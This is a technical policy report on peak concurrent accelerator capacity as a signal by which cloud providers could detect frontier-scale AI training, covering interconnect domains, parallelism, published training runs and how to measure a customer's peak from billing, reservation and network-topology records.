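# Peak concurrent accelerator capacity as a signal of frontier-scale AI training

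## What peak concurrent capacity is and who can see it

Peak concurrent capacity is the largest amount of AI computing hardware that one customer holds at the same time. Cloud companies rent this hardware by the hour, so they already know how much each customer has and for how long. Researchers in AI governance have proposed that these companies use such figures to notice when someone is training a very large AI model, because new capabilities and the risks that come with them tend to appear first in the models that took the most computation to train. The best-known proposals count the total computation a customer has used, called cumulative compute, but customers with the same total can have very different peaks.

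If one customer of a cloud provider rents 500 AI chips for 200 days and another rents 20,000 of the same chips for five days, both use 100,000 chip-days. At a flat hourly price per chip, they also get the same bill, so a provider that looks only at totals cannot tell them apart.

A provider has decent reasons to treat a customer that uses 20,000 chips for five days differently from one that uses 500 chips for half a year, even though their total use is about the same. Training a large model is one of the few kinds of work that need 20,000 chips at once, whereas 500 would suit a modest online service or a long series of small experiments. The 20,000-chip job also takes only five days, so a provider that reviews usage once a month may not learn of it until it is over. If that customer decides to keep the chips for 200 days, its total will be about forty times the other customer's. Using that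 many chips doesn't prove that a customer is doing anything worrying, since it may be simulating the climate, but a provider would have more reason to ask about it.

The capacity a customer "holds" can mean reserved, allocated or active capacity, and each has its own peak. For example, a customer may have reserved 20,000 chips by contract, have 15,000 assigned to it today, and be using 9,000. A provider may also want to ignore brief spikes and count only a sustained peak, the largest capacity that a customer keeps without interruption for some minimum time.

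### The units

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic used in AI, such as a GPU (graphics processing unit) or Google's TPU (tensor processing unit). This report follows *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) in defining a node as a single computer, often with several accelerators; a cluster as a group of linked nodes that can work on one job; and a data center as the facility that houses clusters and supplies their power and cooling.

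A FLOP is one floating-point operation, typically an addition or a multiplication of two numbers. (Some legal texts count "operations", or OP, which also takes in whole-number arithmetic.) FLOP/s is the rate, operations per second. The two relate as distance does to speed, and people mix them up constantly, partly because "FLOPS" can stand for either. Accelerators rarely run at their theoretical top rate, since they spend part of their time waiting for data. Utilisation is the share of that top rate that a job achieves; Heim and colleagues assume 34% in one of their estimates. So

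cumulative compute = number of accelerators × top rate of each × utilisation × time.

Suppose the invented customers' chips can each do at most 10^15 operations per second and run at 40% utilisation. Each customer then uses about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total. Their peak capacities, at the chips' maximum rate, are 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s and 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

A rate in FLOP/s means little without the number format, because a chip performs more operations per second when each number uses fewer bits. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI accelerators, rates a group of 40,000 of its Rubin GPUs at 160 × 10^18 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, 700 × 10^18 with 8-bit numbers and 1,400 × 10^18 for training with 4-bit numbers, a nearly ninefold spread on the same hardware. US export controls adjust for number format by using total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operation rate by the bit length.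 For Rubin, the 8-bit and 4-bit products are equal but the 16-bit product is less than half as large, so TPP narrows the spread without removing it.

Training, inference and reinforcement learning take up most of the hardware discussed here. In training, a model learns from a large body of data by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights. Inference means using a trained model, for example to answer a question. Reinforcement learning combines the two. The model produces many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure grades them, and training pushes the model towards whatever scored well. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), which announces a new AI data center in Atlanta, describes training as no longer one monolithic job but a range of workloads, including reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation. This already makes a training run harder to identify than it was in 2023.

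### Three levels of connection

A count of chips leaves out how fast they can exchange data, and that depends on where they sit.

The fastest links are inside a server or a rack. On NVIDIA's Rubin platform, a link called NVLink carries 3.6 terabytes per second for each GPU and joins 72 GPUs in one rack. According to an NVIDIA table marked as preliminary, NVLink carried 0.9 terabytes per second on Hopper chips, where it joined only eight GPUs, and 1.8 terabytes per second on Blackwell, the generation between Hopper and Rubin.

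A slower network connects racks into a cluster. It gives each Rubin GPU 1.6 terabits (0.2 terabytes) per second, and each Blackwell GPU in Microsoft's Atlanta design 800 gigabits per second. Network speeds are given in bits and conventionally count one direction, while the NVLink figures are in bytes and add both directions. After adjusting for both differences, each GPU's bandwidth between racks is about a ninth of its bandwidth within a rack, in both generations. But the slower network can connect far more GPUs, and Microsoft says a single flat network can hold hundreds of thousands.

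Links between sites form the third level. Microsoft has connected its Atlanta site to one in Wisconsin through a dedicated optical network. MITSMR Middle East's *Microsoft Launches 'World’s First AI Superfactory'* puts the distance at roughly 700 miles. *Infinite scale* gives the amount of fibre Microsoft added across the US in a year (over 120,000 miles) but not the bandwidth between the sites. Whatever the bandwidth, light in glass fibre needs more than five milliseconds to cover 700 miles, compared with about a microsecond to cross a 200-metre building. Microsoft tries to reduce delays even within a building, and gave the Atlanta data center two storeys partly to shorten the cables.

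An interconnect domain is a set of accelerators that can exchange data over one high-speed network. Its size depends on which network is meant, and ranges from 72 chips for the rack to perhaps hundreds of thousands for the cluster. A peak figure is much more informative if it comes with the domain it refers to, because twenty thousand chips in one cluster are far better suited to training one large model than the same number scattered over twenty cities.

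### Compute providers, and why anyone would ask them to check

A compute provider is an organisation that gives others access to this hardware. Most are cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Heim and colleagues also include firms that run clusters mainly for themselves, as Meta does, because a large developer could otherwise avoid every check by using its own clusters instead of another company's.

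*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) set out in detail how these firms should check their large customers. Microsoft had already called for something similar. Egan and Heim started from a gap in US export controls, which stopped Chinese firms from buying advanced chips but not from renting them over the internet. They didn't want to ban renting because, they argued, a provider can see how much computation a customer is using and switch it off at any time, whereas a seller cannot recall a chip once it has left the country. They also had domestic safety in mind, because the few companies that rent out enough hardware could tell a government who is building the most powerful models.

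Egan and Heim took banking as their model. "Know your customer" rules require a bank to establish who its clients are, who ultimately owns them, and whether their transactions look suspicious. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston prompted them to comply. Customers then learned to split large cash transactions into amounts below the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice called structuring. Egan and Heim expected AI developers to try splitting up their computation in the same way.

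A cloud provider can count chips and hours without looking at anything private. Cloud companies promise not to inspect customers' code or data, and some sell services that make inspection technically impossible. The billing system still has to record how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and Heim and colleagues judge this information very hard or impossible for the customer to falsify.

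### The provider's four roles

*Governing Through the Cloud* sorts what a provider could do into four roles. As a securer, the provider guards its buildings and networks to keep customers' models from being stolen. Heim and colleagues think a careful provider and a careful customer can together keep out most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not a state-backed hacking group. Of the four roles, this one has the least to do with peak concurrent capacity.

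A record keeper stores information about who used which hardware and when. The paper rates this as highly feasible because providers already keep such records for billing and maintenance. A provider might hold these records until a regulator or court asks for them, and report unprompted only in defined cases, such as a very large training run.

Verification requires the provider to confirm who the customer is, estimate how much computation it has used, and try to judge from outside whether the work is training, inference or something else. If a developer said it had used its chips to train several small models rather than one large model that might fall under stricter rules, the provider would compare that statement with the pattern of use and flag a mismatch. Without reading the customer's code and data, the provider can't yet establish which data went into a model or which tests the developer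 ran on it.

Finally, the provider acts as an enforcer by refusing, slowing or cutting off access. Today it can do this for a whole account but not for a single model within one, again because it cannot see inside the account. Heim and colleagues keep this role separate from verification because the grounds for cutting someone off may come from elsewhere, such as law enforcement.

All four roles require a willing provider. Several leading developers own their data centers or depend on a cloud company that has invested in them. The authors concede that developers and providers with these ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and they want outside scrutiny in such cases.

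### From totals to rates

Egan and Heim set their threshold in total operations because providers bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hours convert easily into operations. They proposed starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. They considered hardware configuration only as a clue to what a customer was doing. They suggested that a provider unsure whether it was seeing training or inference could start by looking at the type of cluster and how its GPUs were networked.

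In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a December 2023 comment to the US Department of Commerce, Heim and Egan (2023) estimated that finishing a training run of 10^26 operations in 60 days would take at least 48,000 NVIDIA H100 chips at 40% utilisation, all in one high-speed cluster. They noted that inference might use more computation in total, but the copies of a model can sit in many data centers and need fast links only within small groups of chips. If that's right, the size of the connected cluster can distinguish training from inference where total computation might not. Providers could also learn the size early, because at the time a customer who wanted more than 512 accelerators usually had to negotiate with the provider first.

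The number of chips needed to reach a threshold in total operations depends on the assumed duration, utilisation and chip speed. For the same 10^26 operations, Heim and colleagues give around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, which is nearly twice as many chip-days as the earlier estimate. The lower utilisation explains only a small part of the gap. The rest comes from the implied peak speed per chip, which is about 6 × 10^14 operations per second, compared with the 10^15 implied by the earlier estimate.

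*Governing Through the Cloud* also contains the clearest early argument for watching the rate as well as the total. Heim and colleagues advise providers to estimate both, because a customer could train part of a model with one provider, stop, and continue with the next. For example, a developer could split a 60-day run on 48,000 chips among four providers, moving to a new one every 15 days. Each provider would record 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the threshold, which would not trigger even the early warning that Heim and Egan had suggested at 50%. But each would also see one customer using 48,000 connected chips, which is hard to miss. Splitting the run across four providers at the same time would defeat this check as well, but the developer would have to train over the slow links between sites.

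Providers' billing records and metadata still look usable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 technical mechanisms and rates these records as deployable now. It rates identity checks on large customers lower, as "near-term", mainly because providers would have to coordinate with one another. Ansari also points out that the records have gaps no single provider can fill, because each company sees only its own customers and none sees chips that a developer keeps on its own premises. The legal basis for reporting has weakened, at least in the United States, where the executive order that had begun to impose reporting duties on cloud companies lasted only from October 2023 to January 2025.

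The usefulness of peak concurrent capacity as a signal therefore depends on two questions. The first is whether a provider can measure it, given that one customer may hold several accounts, reserve more chips than it uses, and spread them over several networks. The second is whether a high peak identifies frontier-scale training runs, or mostly identifies large but ordinary customers while missing a developer that trains for longer on fewer chips.

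## Why a frontier training run needs many connected accelerators at once

Peak capacity is a useful signal only if training a frontier model requires many chips with fast links between them. Heim and colleagues observe that developers train advanced models in data centers with tens of thousands of accelerators. Developers do this partly because they want a run to finish within months, and partly because the chips have to exchange data throughout the run.

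### How long developers are willing to wait

Given enough time, a developer could in principle do any amount of training computation on a few chips. As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, was still that of xAI's Grok 4 model, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If each chip achieves 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, roughly an H100 at 40% utilisation, a run of that size takes 14.5 million chip-days, which is 100 days on 145,000 chips, two years on 20,000, or about 40,000 years on one.

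In practice, developers finish training runs in less than two years. Epoch AI analysed 38 large language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by compute when it came out, and found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year. Training compute for frontier language models grew about fivefold a year over the same period. Most of that growth, about 3.6-fold a year, must therefore have come from doing more computation per second, through more chips, faster chips or better use of them.

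Why not run for longer? Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, modelled a developer who has a fixed budget and wants as much computation as possible by a deadline T. Hardware gets cheaper every year, so it pays to wait, but a run that starts at time S has only T − S left. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, the total per dollar is proportional to

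e^(gS) × (T − S),

which is largest when T − S = 1/g. With their estimate of g = 0.281 a year for hardware, the best run lasts 3.6 years. Other things also improve while the developer waits, and each of them shortens the run. Better algorithms bring it down to 1.2 years, and growing budgets on top of that to 6.5 months. The budget effect weakens if the developer can add newly bought chips halfway through, and in that case the answer is 10.2 months. Epoch AI's later update, with newer growth rates, gives 8.6 months, with a 90% interval from 6.1 to 14.2. It expects actual run lengths to reach that limit around 2027. After that, growth in total compute would have to come entirely from the rate.

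*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, checked this model against past training runs and found them consistent with every upper bound except the shortest. But the post argues that two of the model's assumptions are false and that the data don't support its account of how researchers behave. Nine months is therefore better read as a rough description of what leading developers do than as a law. The reasoning also depends on competition, because the disadvantage of a slow run is that someone who starts later gets a better model. That wouldn't matter to a developer who is content with last year's frontier and wants to attract little attention.

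Customers who rent have a further reason to keep runs short. Hardware prices fall over time, so a renter can save money by waiting until shortly before the deadline and then training briefly on many more GPUs. Sevilla and colleagues limit this argument to runs that need a small fraction of the available capacity, and they did not study it in depth. A customer who wants 100,000 chips is unlikely to find them free at the last minute. Still, the incentive encourages cloud customers to use more chips at once for the same total compute, which makes large training runs easier for a provider to spot by monitoring peak use.

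### What the chips send one another

In each step of training, the model processes a batch of text, often millions of tokens (words or parts of words), and the chips compute a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would have improved the model's predictions. They then apply the change, and the next step begins from the updated model. In synchronous training, the standard method, no chip can start the next step until all of them have finished the current one. *Agora* (2026), a paper on decentralised training, describes accelerators advancing in lockstep, so that a single slow or failed device stalls the whole run.

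Large models don't fit on one chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, while 10^12 parameters at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes. The parameters alone would fill 25 H100s, and gradients and other working data need several times as much memory again. Developers therefore split the model as well as the data across chips, usually by combining several methods.

Data parallelism keeps several copies of the model, called replicas, and gives each a different share of the batch. Once per step, the replicas add up their gradients so that they all make the same update. Each replica sends an amount of data comparable to the size of the whole model, but it can do so while still computing, so this traffic can use slower links.

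Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices across several chips, so that each chip performs part of the same multiplication. The chips must combine their partial results inside every layer, both when computing predictions and when computing gradients. They do this so often that developers normally use chips connected by the fastest links. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, Meta split each matrix among the eight GPUs of one server, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

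Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers. One group of chips handles the first few layers and passes its output to the group with the next few, and gradients later travel back the same way. Each message goes only to a neighbour, so it can cross the slower network between servers. The price is idle time, since the later groups have nothing to do at the start of a step and the earlier ones nothing at certain points near its end. Meta gives the ratio of idle to useful time as

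(P − 1) / (V × M),

where P is the number of groups, M the number of small portions into which each replica's share of the batch is cut, and V the number of separate blocks of layers that each group handles. With 16 groups, 64 portions and V = 1, idle time is 23% of useful time.

Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers contain a large number of sub-networks ("experts") and each token uses only a few of them. Developers place the experts on different chips, so each of these layers has to send every token to its experts and return the results. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spread the experts of its V3 model over 64 GPUs in eight servers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the resulting ratio of computation to communication at about 1:1, which would waste a lot of time if the chips did one after the other. DeepSeek limited each token to four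 servers and rearranged the schedule so that almost all of the communication happened during computation.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives a rule for the bandwidth needed to hide expert traffic behind computation. For DeepSeek's newer model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, each gigabyte per second of bandwidth is enough for about 6.1 × 10^12 operations per second. NVIDIA's GB300 chip peaks at 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so by this rule it would need about 370 gigabytes per second to run at full speed. NVLink carries 900 gigabytes per second in each direction inside a rack, but many clusters provide only 50 between racks.

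Meta arranged these methods for Llama 3 according to their communication needs. It put tensor parallelism inside the server, followed by context parallelism (which divides up very long inputs), then pipeline parallelism, and finally data parallelism across the widest part of the network. Delay grows quickly with distance in such a network. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, reports that data takes seven times as long to reach a GPU in another nearby rack as one in the same rack, 15 times as long to reach one in another zone of the building, and 30 times as long to reach one in another building.

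### How much data the replicas exchange

Take a model with 10^12 parameters and 16-bit gradients. At two bytes each, every replica produces 2 terabytes of gradients per step.

Replicas can add these up by passing them around a ring, which is the method Salpekar and colleagues chose. With N replicas, each one divides its gradients into N portions and sends one portion at a time to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the result on. After N − 1 rounds, every replica holds the finished sum for one portion. Another N − 1 rounds distribute the finished portions to everyone. Each replica therefore sends

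2 × (N − 1)/N × 2 TB

per step, and receives the same amount. That comes to 2 terabytes with two replicas, 3.75 with 16, and close to 4 with many.

If a step takes 10 seconds, each replica in a ring of 16 needs 375 gigabytes (3 terabits) per second of bandwidth in each direction. Steps on Meta's cluster of about 100,000 GPUs last around 20 seconds, which would halve the required bandwidth. But Meta does the exchange during the backward part of the computation, which leaves less time than the full step and raises the requirement. Meta also summed Llama 3's gradients in 32-bit format, which doubles the traffic in the first half of the exchange.

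The chips of a replica share the load of three terabits per second. If a replica consists of 128 GPUs, as it did in the main stage of training Llama 3.1 405B (8-way tensor times 16-way pipeline parallelism), each GPU sends about 23 gigabits per second, or 6% of what its 400-gigabit network connection can carry. That would fit even at the top level of Meta's network, where each GPU gets only about a seventh of its connection's full speed if all of them send at once. But two replicas at different sites, joined by a single ordinary 100-gigabit long-distance line, would need 160 seconds to exchange gradients after every 10 seconds of computing.

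So a developer can spread a training run across several buildings if the links between them carry the terabits per second that the gradient exchange needs. Tensor and expert parallelism need much tighter connections, but only between chips in the same replica. Salpekar and colleagues built their system around this difference. They keep each replica, with thousands of GPUs, within one building, and the replicas exchange gradients across buildings. Low-communication training, in which the replicas synchronise less often, further loosens the requirement on the links between them. A provider may therefore see a frontier run as several tightly connected clusters with unusually fast links between them, instead of one enormous cluster.

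### Runs with published figures

Developers have documented a few large runs well enough to compare these ideas with practice.

| Run | Chips used at once | Fastest links | Network beyond them, per GPU | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | up to 16,384 H100 | 8 GPUs per server | 400 Gbit/s | at least 78 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 2,048 H800 | 8 GPUs per server | 400 Gbit/s | 56 days |
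| Beam, pre-training only (Reflection, 2026) | 6,144 GB300 | 72 GPUs per rack | 400 Gbit/s | 21.9 days |

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives a figure of 30.84 million GPU-hours for Llama, which would take 78 days with all 16,384 GPUs working throughout. Meta reached a utilisation of 38% to 43%.

DeepSeek-V3 complicates the case for setting a high threshold. It took 2.788 million GPU-hours, an eleventh of Llama's total, on H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA slowed down for the Chinese market. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* rates it as equal to Llama or better. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by DeepSeek's own engineers, contrasts its 2,048 chips with the tens or hundreds of thousands in the clusters of Google, Meta, xAI and others. Much of the saving came from the model's design. Only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active for any one token, according to *Technical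 Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). Some observers doubt DeepSeek's figures. If the figures are right, DeepSeek reduced the total GPU-hours needed for a model of that quality, but a run with a larger total would still need more chips to finish in the same time. Llama's GPU-hours would have taken 21 months on 2,048 chips.

The best documented recent training run produced Beam, the first open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) from the American company Reflection. Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active per token. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the other eight as spares, which ran less urgent work until they were needed. At that rate, the run's 6,144 GPUs occupied 96 racks containing 6,912 GPUs, so the allocation was an eighth larger than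 the run. The engineers kept expert parallelism inside the racks, as the bandwidth arithmetic above suggests.

Beam's utilisation was low, at 21% when the run was going smoothly and 18% on average. The run also lost time to failures, restarts and other uses of the cluster, so only 77% of the 21.9 days went into steps that contributed to the final model. Overall, the chips delivered about 14% of their theoretical maximum. A provider that assumed 40%, as Heim and Egan did in 2023, would have overestimated the total compute nearly threefold.

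Comparing Beam with Llama by chip count would also mislead a provider. Reflection trained Beam on well under half as many GPUs as Meta used for Llama, but each was more than twice as fast, so the theoretical peaks are close, at 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second for Beam and 1.6 × 10^19 for Llama. However, Beam's pre-training took only about 3.3 × 10^24 operations (six times the active parameters times 23.8 trillion tokens), while Meta planned 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama. Beam used less compute because its run was shorter and its utilisation was lower.

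Meta has since published details of much larger jobs. Salpekar and colleagues describe a recurring job with a two-trillion-parameter model on about 32,000 GPUs. They recorded 678 interruptions, or 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day. If each server held eight GPUs, the log covers about 74 days of training. They also tested how their system recovers from failures on 98,000 GPUs, but this was not a complete training run.

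The companies with the most capable models no longer publish how many chips they trained on, for how long, or at what utilisation. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* noted this about o1 and o3, which OpenAI announced in late 2024. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* fills such gaps with estimates based on a model's design and data or on its hardware and training time, but Epoch warns that its coverage depends on what companies make public. All three runs in the table produced open-weight models, and the newest used less than a hundredth of the computation that Epoch estimates for Grok 4. The published record therefore supports the physical argument at thousands to tens of thousands of chips. Above that, the evidence is mostly estimates and Meta's engineering tests.

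### What keeps developers from using even more chips

Batch size is one limit on how much a developer can speed up a run by adding chips. In the main stage of Llama 3.1 405B, each batch held 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens. When Meta doubled the number of GPUs from 8,192 to 16,384, it kept the batch the same, so each replica's share fell from 32 sequences to 16 and utilisation dropped from 43% to 41%. This loss is small, but it grows as more replicas share the same batch. A batch of 2,048 sequences can feed at most 2,048 replicas, or about 262,000 GPUs at 128 per replica. At that point each pipeline would process only one sequence per batch, and with V = 1 the idle time would be 15 times the useful time. The developer can enlarge the batch, but beyond some size more data hardly improves each update, so the extra computation is largely wasted.

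Developers could instead spread each replica over more chips, but network delay limits the speedup. The chips in a replica wait for one another in every layer. Doubling the number of chips halves the time each one computes between exchanges, while the delay of each exchange stays the same or grows as the group extends into more racks. NVIDIA's larger racks lessen this problem.

Hardware failures have received the most attention lately. Llama 3.1 405B suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and Meta still kept more than 90% of the time productive. On Meta's later job with 32,000 GPUs the figure was 95% to 97%. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes, and restarting everything takes up to 10 of them. That leaves 8 minutes in 18, or 44%. On these numbers, roughly tripling the chips from 32,000 to 100,000 raises the useful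 capacity by less than half. (The 18 minutes is also a good deal worse than scaling up from the smaller job would suggest, which would be about 50.)

Their remedy lets the remaining replicas keep training while a failed one restarts and catches up. In the test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the pause to 3 minutes and raised productive time to 80%. They checked the effect on model quality only in a run with 256 GPUs and found no significant harm. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each group of machines extra shares of the data, so that other groups can cover for one that fails. In simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs, training took 40% to 50% less time than with conventional replication, but the chips did two to three times as much computation. Very large runs are therefore still possible despite failures, but they need extra time or computation. With Meta's method, the number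 of chips at work rises and falls during a run, even if the customer's allocation stays constant.

### Which training the argument covers

This argument concerns synchronous pre-training, the long first stage of training. It is strongest for a developer who wants a near-frontier model within months and so must do a very large amount of computation in that time. It is much weaker for a developer who can wait, or whose algorithms need less computation to reach the same performance.

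Later training stages can use accelerators quite differently. Reflection used about 10,500 GPUs for Beam's reinforcement learning, far more than for pre-training, but four or five of them generated the model's attempts at tasks for every one that trained it. The GPUs generating attempts need regular copies of the updated model but don't take part in the exchange of gradients. Beam also went through an intermediate stage that extended the length of text it could handle and improved its programming, among other things. The two main parts of that stage took less than four days in total.

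## How to measure a customer's peak from reservation and network records

Someone counting the GPUs behind Beam could report at least three peaks: the 6,144 used for pre-training, the 6,912 in the racks that held them, or the roughly 10,500 that Reflection later used for reinforcement learning. To make figures comparable across customers, a provider has to take six steps in order. It joins the accounts that belong to one customer, chooses whether to count reserved, allocated or active chips, groups the chips by network, converts them to operations per second, sets a minimum duration, and takes the maximum. A different choice at a single step can change the result severalfold.

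### What providers already record

Heim and colleagues sorted the data that providers hold into five groups. They relied on conversations with providers and on the privacy policies of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft and three smaller companies (CoreWeave, FluidStack and Lambda Labs).

| Type of record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify or disguise it? |
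|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | yes | much of it |
| Billing-related technical data | hardware requested, hours of use | yes | very hard or impossible |
| Cluster-level technical data | power consumption, network traffic between servers | yes | yes, by changing the job, probably at some cost in speed |
| Node-level technical data | how busy each accelerator and its memory are | some do | yes, by changing the job, probably at some cost in speed |
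| Workload-level data | code, training data, settings | no | providers normally cannot inspect it |

A peak figure depends mostly on the information in the second row, which is the hardest to falsify. But we have to identify the customer first, and that depends on the first row, which is the easiest to falsify.

Heim and colleagues, who interviewed providers between October 2023 and February 2024, note that no major provider publishes its exact procedures for allocating, measuring and invoicing. The public manuals describe only what customers can look up about their own machines. That information is the minimum a provider must have, since it cannot tell customers where their machines are without a record of the location.

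### Joining one customer's accounts

Even an honest company may spread its machines over many accounts, one for each team or product. Google Cloud's *View reserved capacity* describes reservations that several projects share but that customers can view only in the project where Google created them. If a provider counted the reserved machines under that project and the running machines under the projects that use them, adding the two would count the same chips twice.

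Separate companies with a common owner are harder to link. Providers hold legal names, tax identifiers, bank details, identity documents and the addresses from which people log in. Heim and Egan recommended also asking for key personnel and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control a company), so that two shell companies with the same owner would show up as one customer. Banks sometimes commission intelligence reports on high-risk clients, and Heim and colleagues think providers could do the same because so few customers rent at this scale. They still list reliably linking accounts to real people and companies as unfinished work, and mention websites that claim to use neural networks to produce convincing fake identity documents.

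Network records can help a provider check whether two accounts belong to the same customer without relying on paperwork. Providers normally keep different customers' machines apart on the fast network, and Heim and colleagues treat traffic between servers as a sign that the servers are working on the same job, even when nobody can tell what the job is. If machines in two supposedly unrelated accounts exchange a lot of data, a provider could count the accounts as one customer until someone explains the traffic.

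A customer may also rent from several providers. For customers close to a reporting threshold, Heim and Egan suggest a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. Providers could use it to identify a developer that rents under its own name everywhere, but not one that uses a different subsidiary with each provider, unless they also compare owners.

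### Reserved, allocated or active chips

Contracts and reservations are the earliest evidence of a customer's peak. A sample record in Google Cloud's manual shows a request for 100 virtual machines from 20 July to 5 August 2026. (A virtual machine is a computer defined in software that runs on a physical server. For AI work it often takes up the whole server.) When Google approves such a request, it creates an empty reservation, then adds the machines on the start date. The provider therefore knows the size, location and end date of the allocation before the customer uses any chips.

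The record of a running reservation counts the machines reserved, the machines the customer can deploy, and the machines deployed. One sample has 18 reserved, 18 deployable and two deployed. Each machine has four GPUs, so the customer has reserved 72 GPUs and deployed eight. Another sample, taken during maintenance, has 36 reserved, 33 deployable and 35 deployed, presumably because a machine under repair still counts as deployed. These numbers are illustrations for a manual, but they show that reserved and deployed capacity can differ widely in a routine record.

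Google labels the third count "in use", but this means only that the customer has started the machine. The GPUs inside may be idle, so the count measures what this report calls allocated capacity. To measure active capacity, a provider needs a measure of chip activity, such as utilisation or power draw.

Bills cover allocated capacity over time, including machines rented without a reservation. According to Heim and colleagues, providers bill these on-demand machines in units ranging from seconds to hours, and reserved ones in units from days to months. A monthly sum of chip-hours does not show the peak, so the provider needs the start and end times of each rental. It sorts them chronologically, adds the chips at each start and subtracts them at each end. The running total is the customer's capacity at each moment.

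Coarse billing can inflate that total slightly. Suppose a customer returns a server at 10:10 and rents the same one again at 10:20, and the provider charges by the full hour. Both charges cover the hour from 10:00, so the total includes the server twice. A provider can avoid this by tracking each machine's identity. It rarely has to count fractions of a chip because, as Heim and Egan point out, customers usually don't share an accelerator.

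There are two kinds of scheduler log, and a provider may have only one of them. The provider's management software assigns machines to customers and records each assignment. The customer then typically runs a second scheduler, often the open-source program Slurm, to assign jobs to those machines. The second scheduler's log would show, for example, that 16,000 of a customer's 20,000 chips worked on a single job, but the provider has that log only if it runs the scheduler for the customer.

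Allocated capacity is the best default for a peak figure because it comes directly from billing records. Reserved capacity is useful as a forecast, but it leaves out on-demand machines. To count every chip the customer could be using, a provider should add together the reserved chips and any allocated chips outside a reservation. Active capacity is closest to what a training run used, but some providers don't collect the data to measure it.

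### Grouping chips by interconnect domain

After counting the chips the customer holds, the provider needs to determine which of them can work together. Ansari lists the GPU network's layout among the records providers already keep for commercial reasons, and several cloud companies show part of this layout to customers who want to place their machines close together.

Google Cloud describes a hierarchy of hosts (single servers), sub-blocks, blocks and clusters. On its A4X machines, a sub-block consists of 18 virtual machines with a total of 72 GPUs on one NVLink system. A cluster consists of blocks on a common non-blocking network, which lets all its machines communicate at full speed at the same time. Customers can see the same levels of detail for TPUs, Google's own chips, before or after setting them up, according to Google Cloud's *View the topology and health status of All Capacity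 Mode reservations*.

AWS gives customers identifiers instead of named levels. AWS's *How Amazon EC2 topology works* explains that each running machine comes with a list of three or four network nodes, ordered from the top of the network down to the node the machine connects to. Each identifier stands for a group of similar switches, according to NVIDIA's *AWS Topology Provider*. In AWS's example, machines 1 and 2 share a node in the bottom layer, machine 3 shares a node with them in the middle layer, and machine 4 shares only the top one. The largest group is therefore two machines at the bottom layer, three at the middle layer and four at the top.

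Oracle provides a similar record of the RDMA network for its bare-metal servers, which are physical machines that customers rent whole. RDMA lets one machine read another's memory directly. Pulumi (2024), whose software manages cloud machines, lets users filter these servers by local block, network block and "HPC island".

For frontier training, the sensible boundary of a domain is the widest group of machines within which replicas can exchange gradients without seriously slowing the run. Google's "cluster" seems close to that. If a provider drew the boundary around the rack, no customer with 72-GPU racks could have a peak above 72. If it drew the boundary around a whole region, it would add up machines that have no fast connection to each other.

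AWS's labels are less clear on this point. AWS warns that communication between two reservations under different middle-layer nodes will be inefficient, which seems to put the boundary at the middle layer, but an inefficient link can still be fast enough. Even the top level of Meta's network for Llama 3, where bandwidth per GPU was lowest, could have carried the gradient exchange in the earlier example. AWS's sample records list the nodes that connect the machines but not the links' bandwidth, so a provider has to take that from its own network plans. It should publish the minimum bandwidth per chip that it used to define a domain, so that others can compare its figures with another provider's. A domain can span several sites if the links between them meet that minimum.

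Unused reservations are harder to locate in the network than running machines. AWS shows a customer only the upper part of the network path to its reserved capacity until the customer launches machines there. For running machines, *DescribeInstanceTopology* covers only certain types and a single zone, and recent changes may take a little while to appear. These limits apply to the customer's view, but AWS itself presumably knows where its reserved servers are. A short delay hardly matters if the provider measures a peak over hours or days.

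A provider can also partition a physical network so that machines exchange data only within their own group. Oracle's *High Performance Computing* describes a service in which customers create an empty network group and add or delete machines one by one. The groups' membership lists show which machines can communicate now, while the physical topology shows which could communicate if the settings changed. If a customer divides 20,000 chips on one physical network into four groups of 5,000, the membership lists suggest a peak of 5,000 chips, but the topology suggests 20,000. The higher figure is safer for spotting large runs early, because the customer can rearrange its groups.

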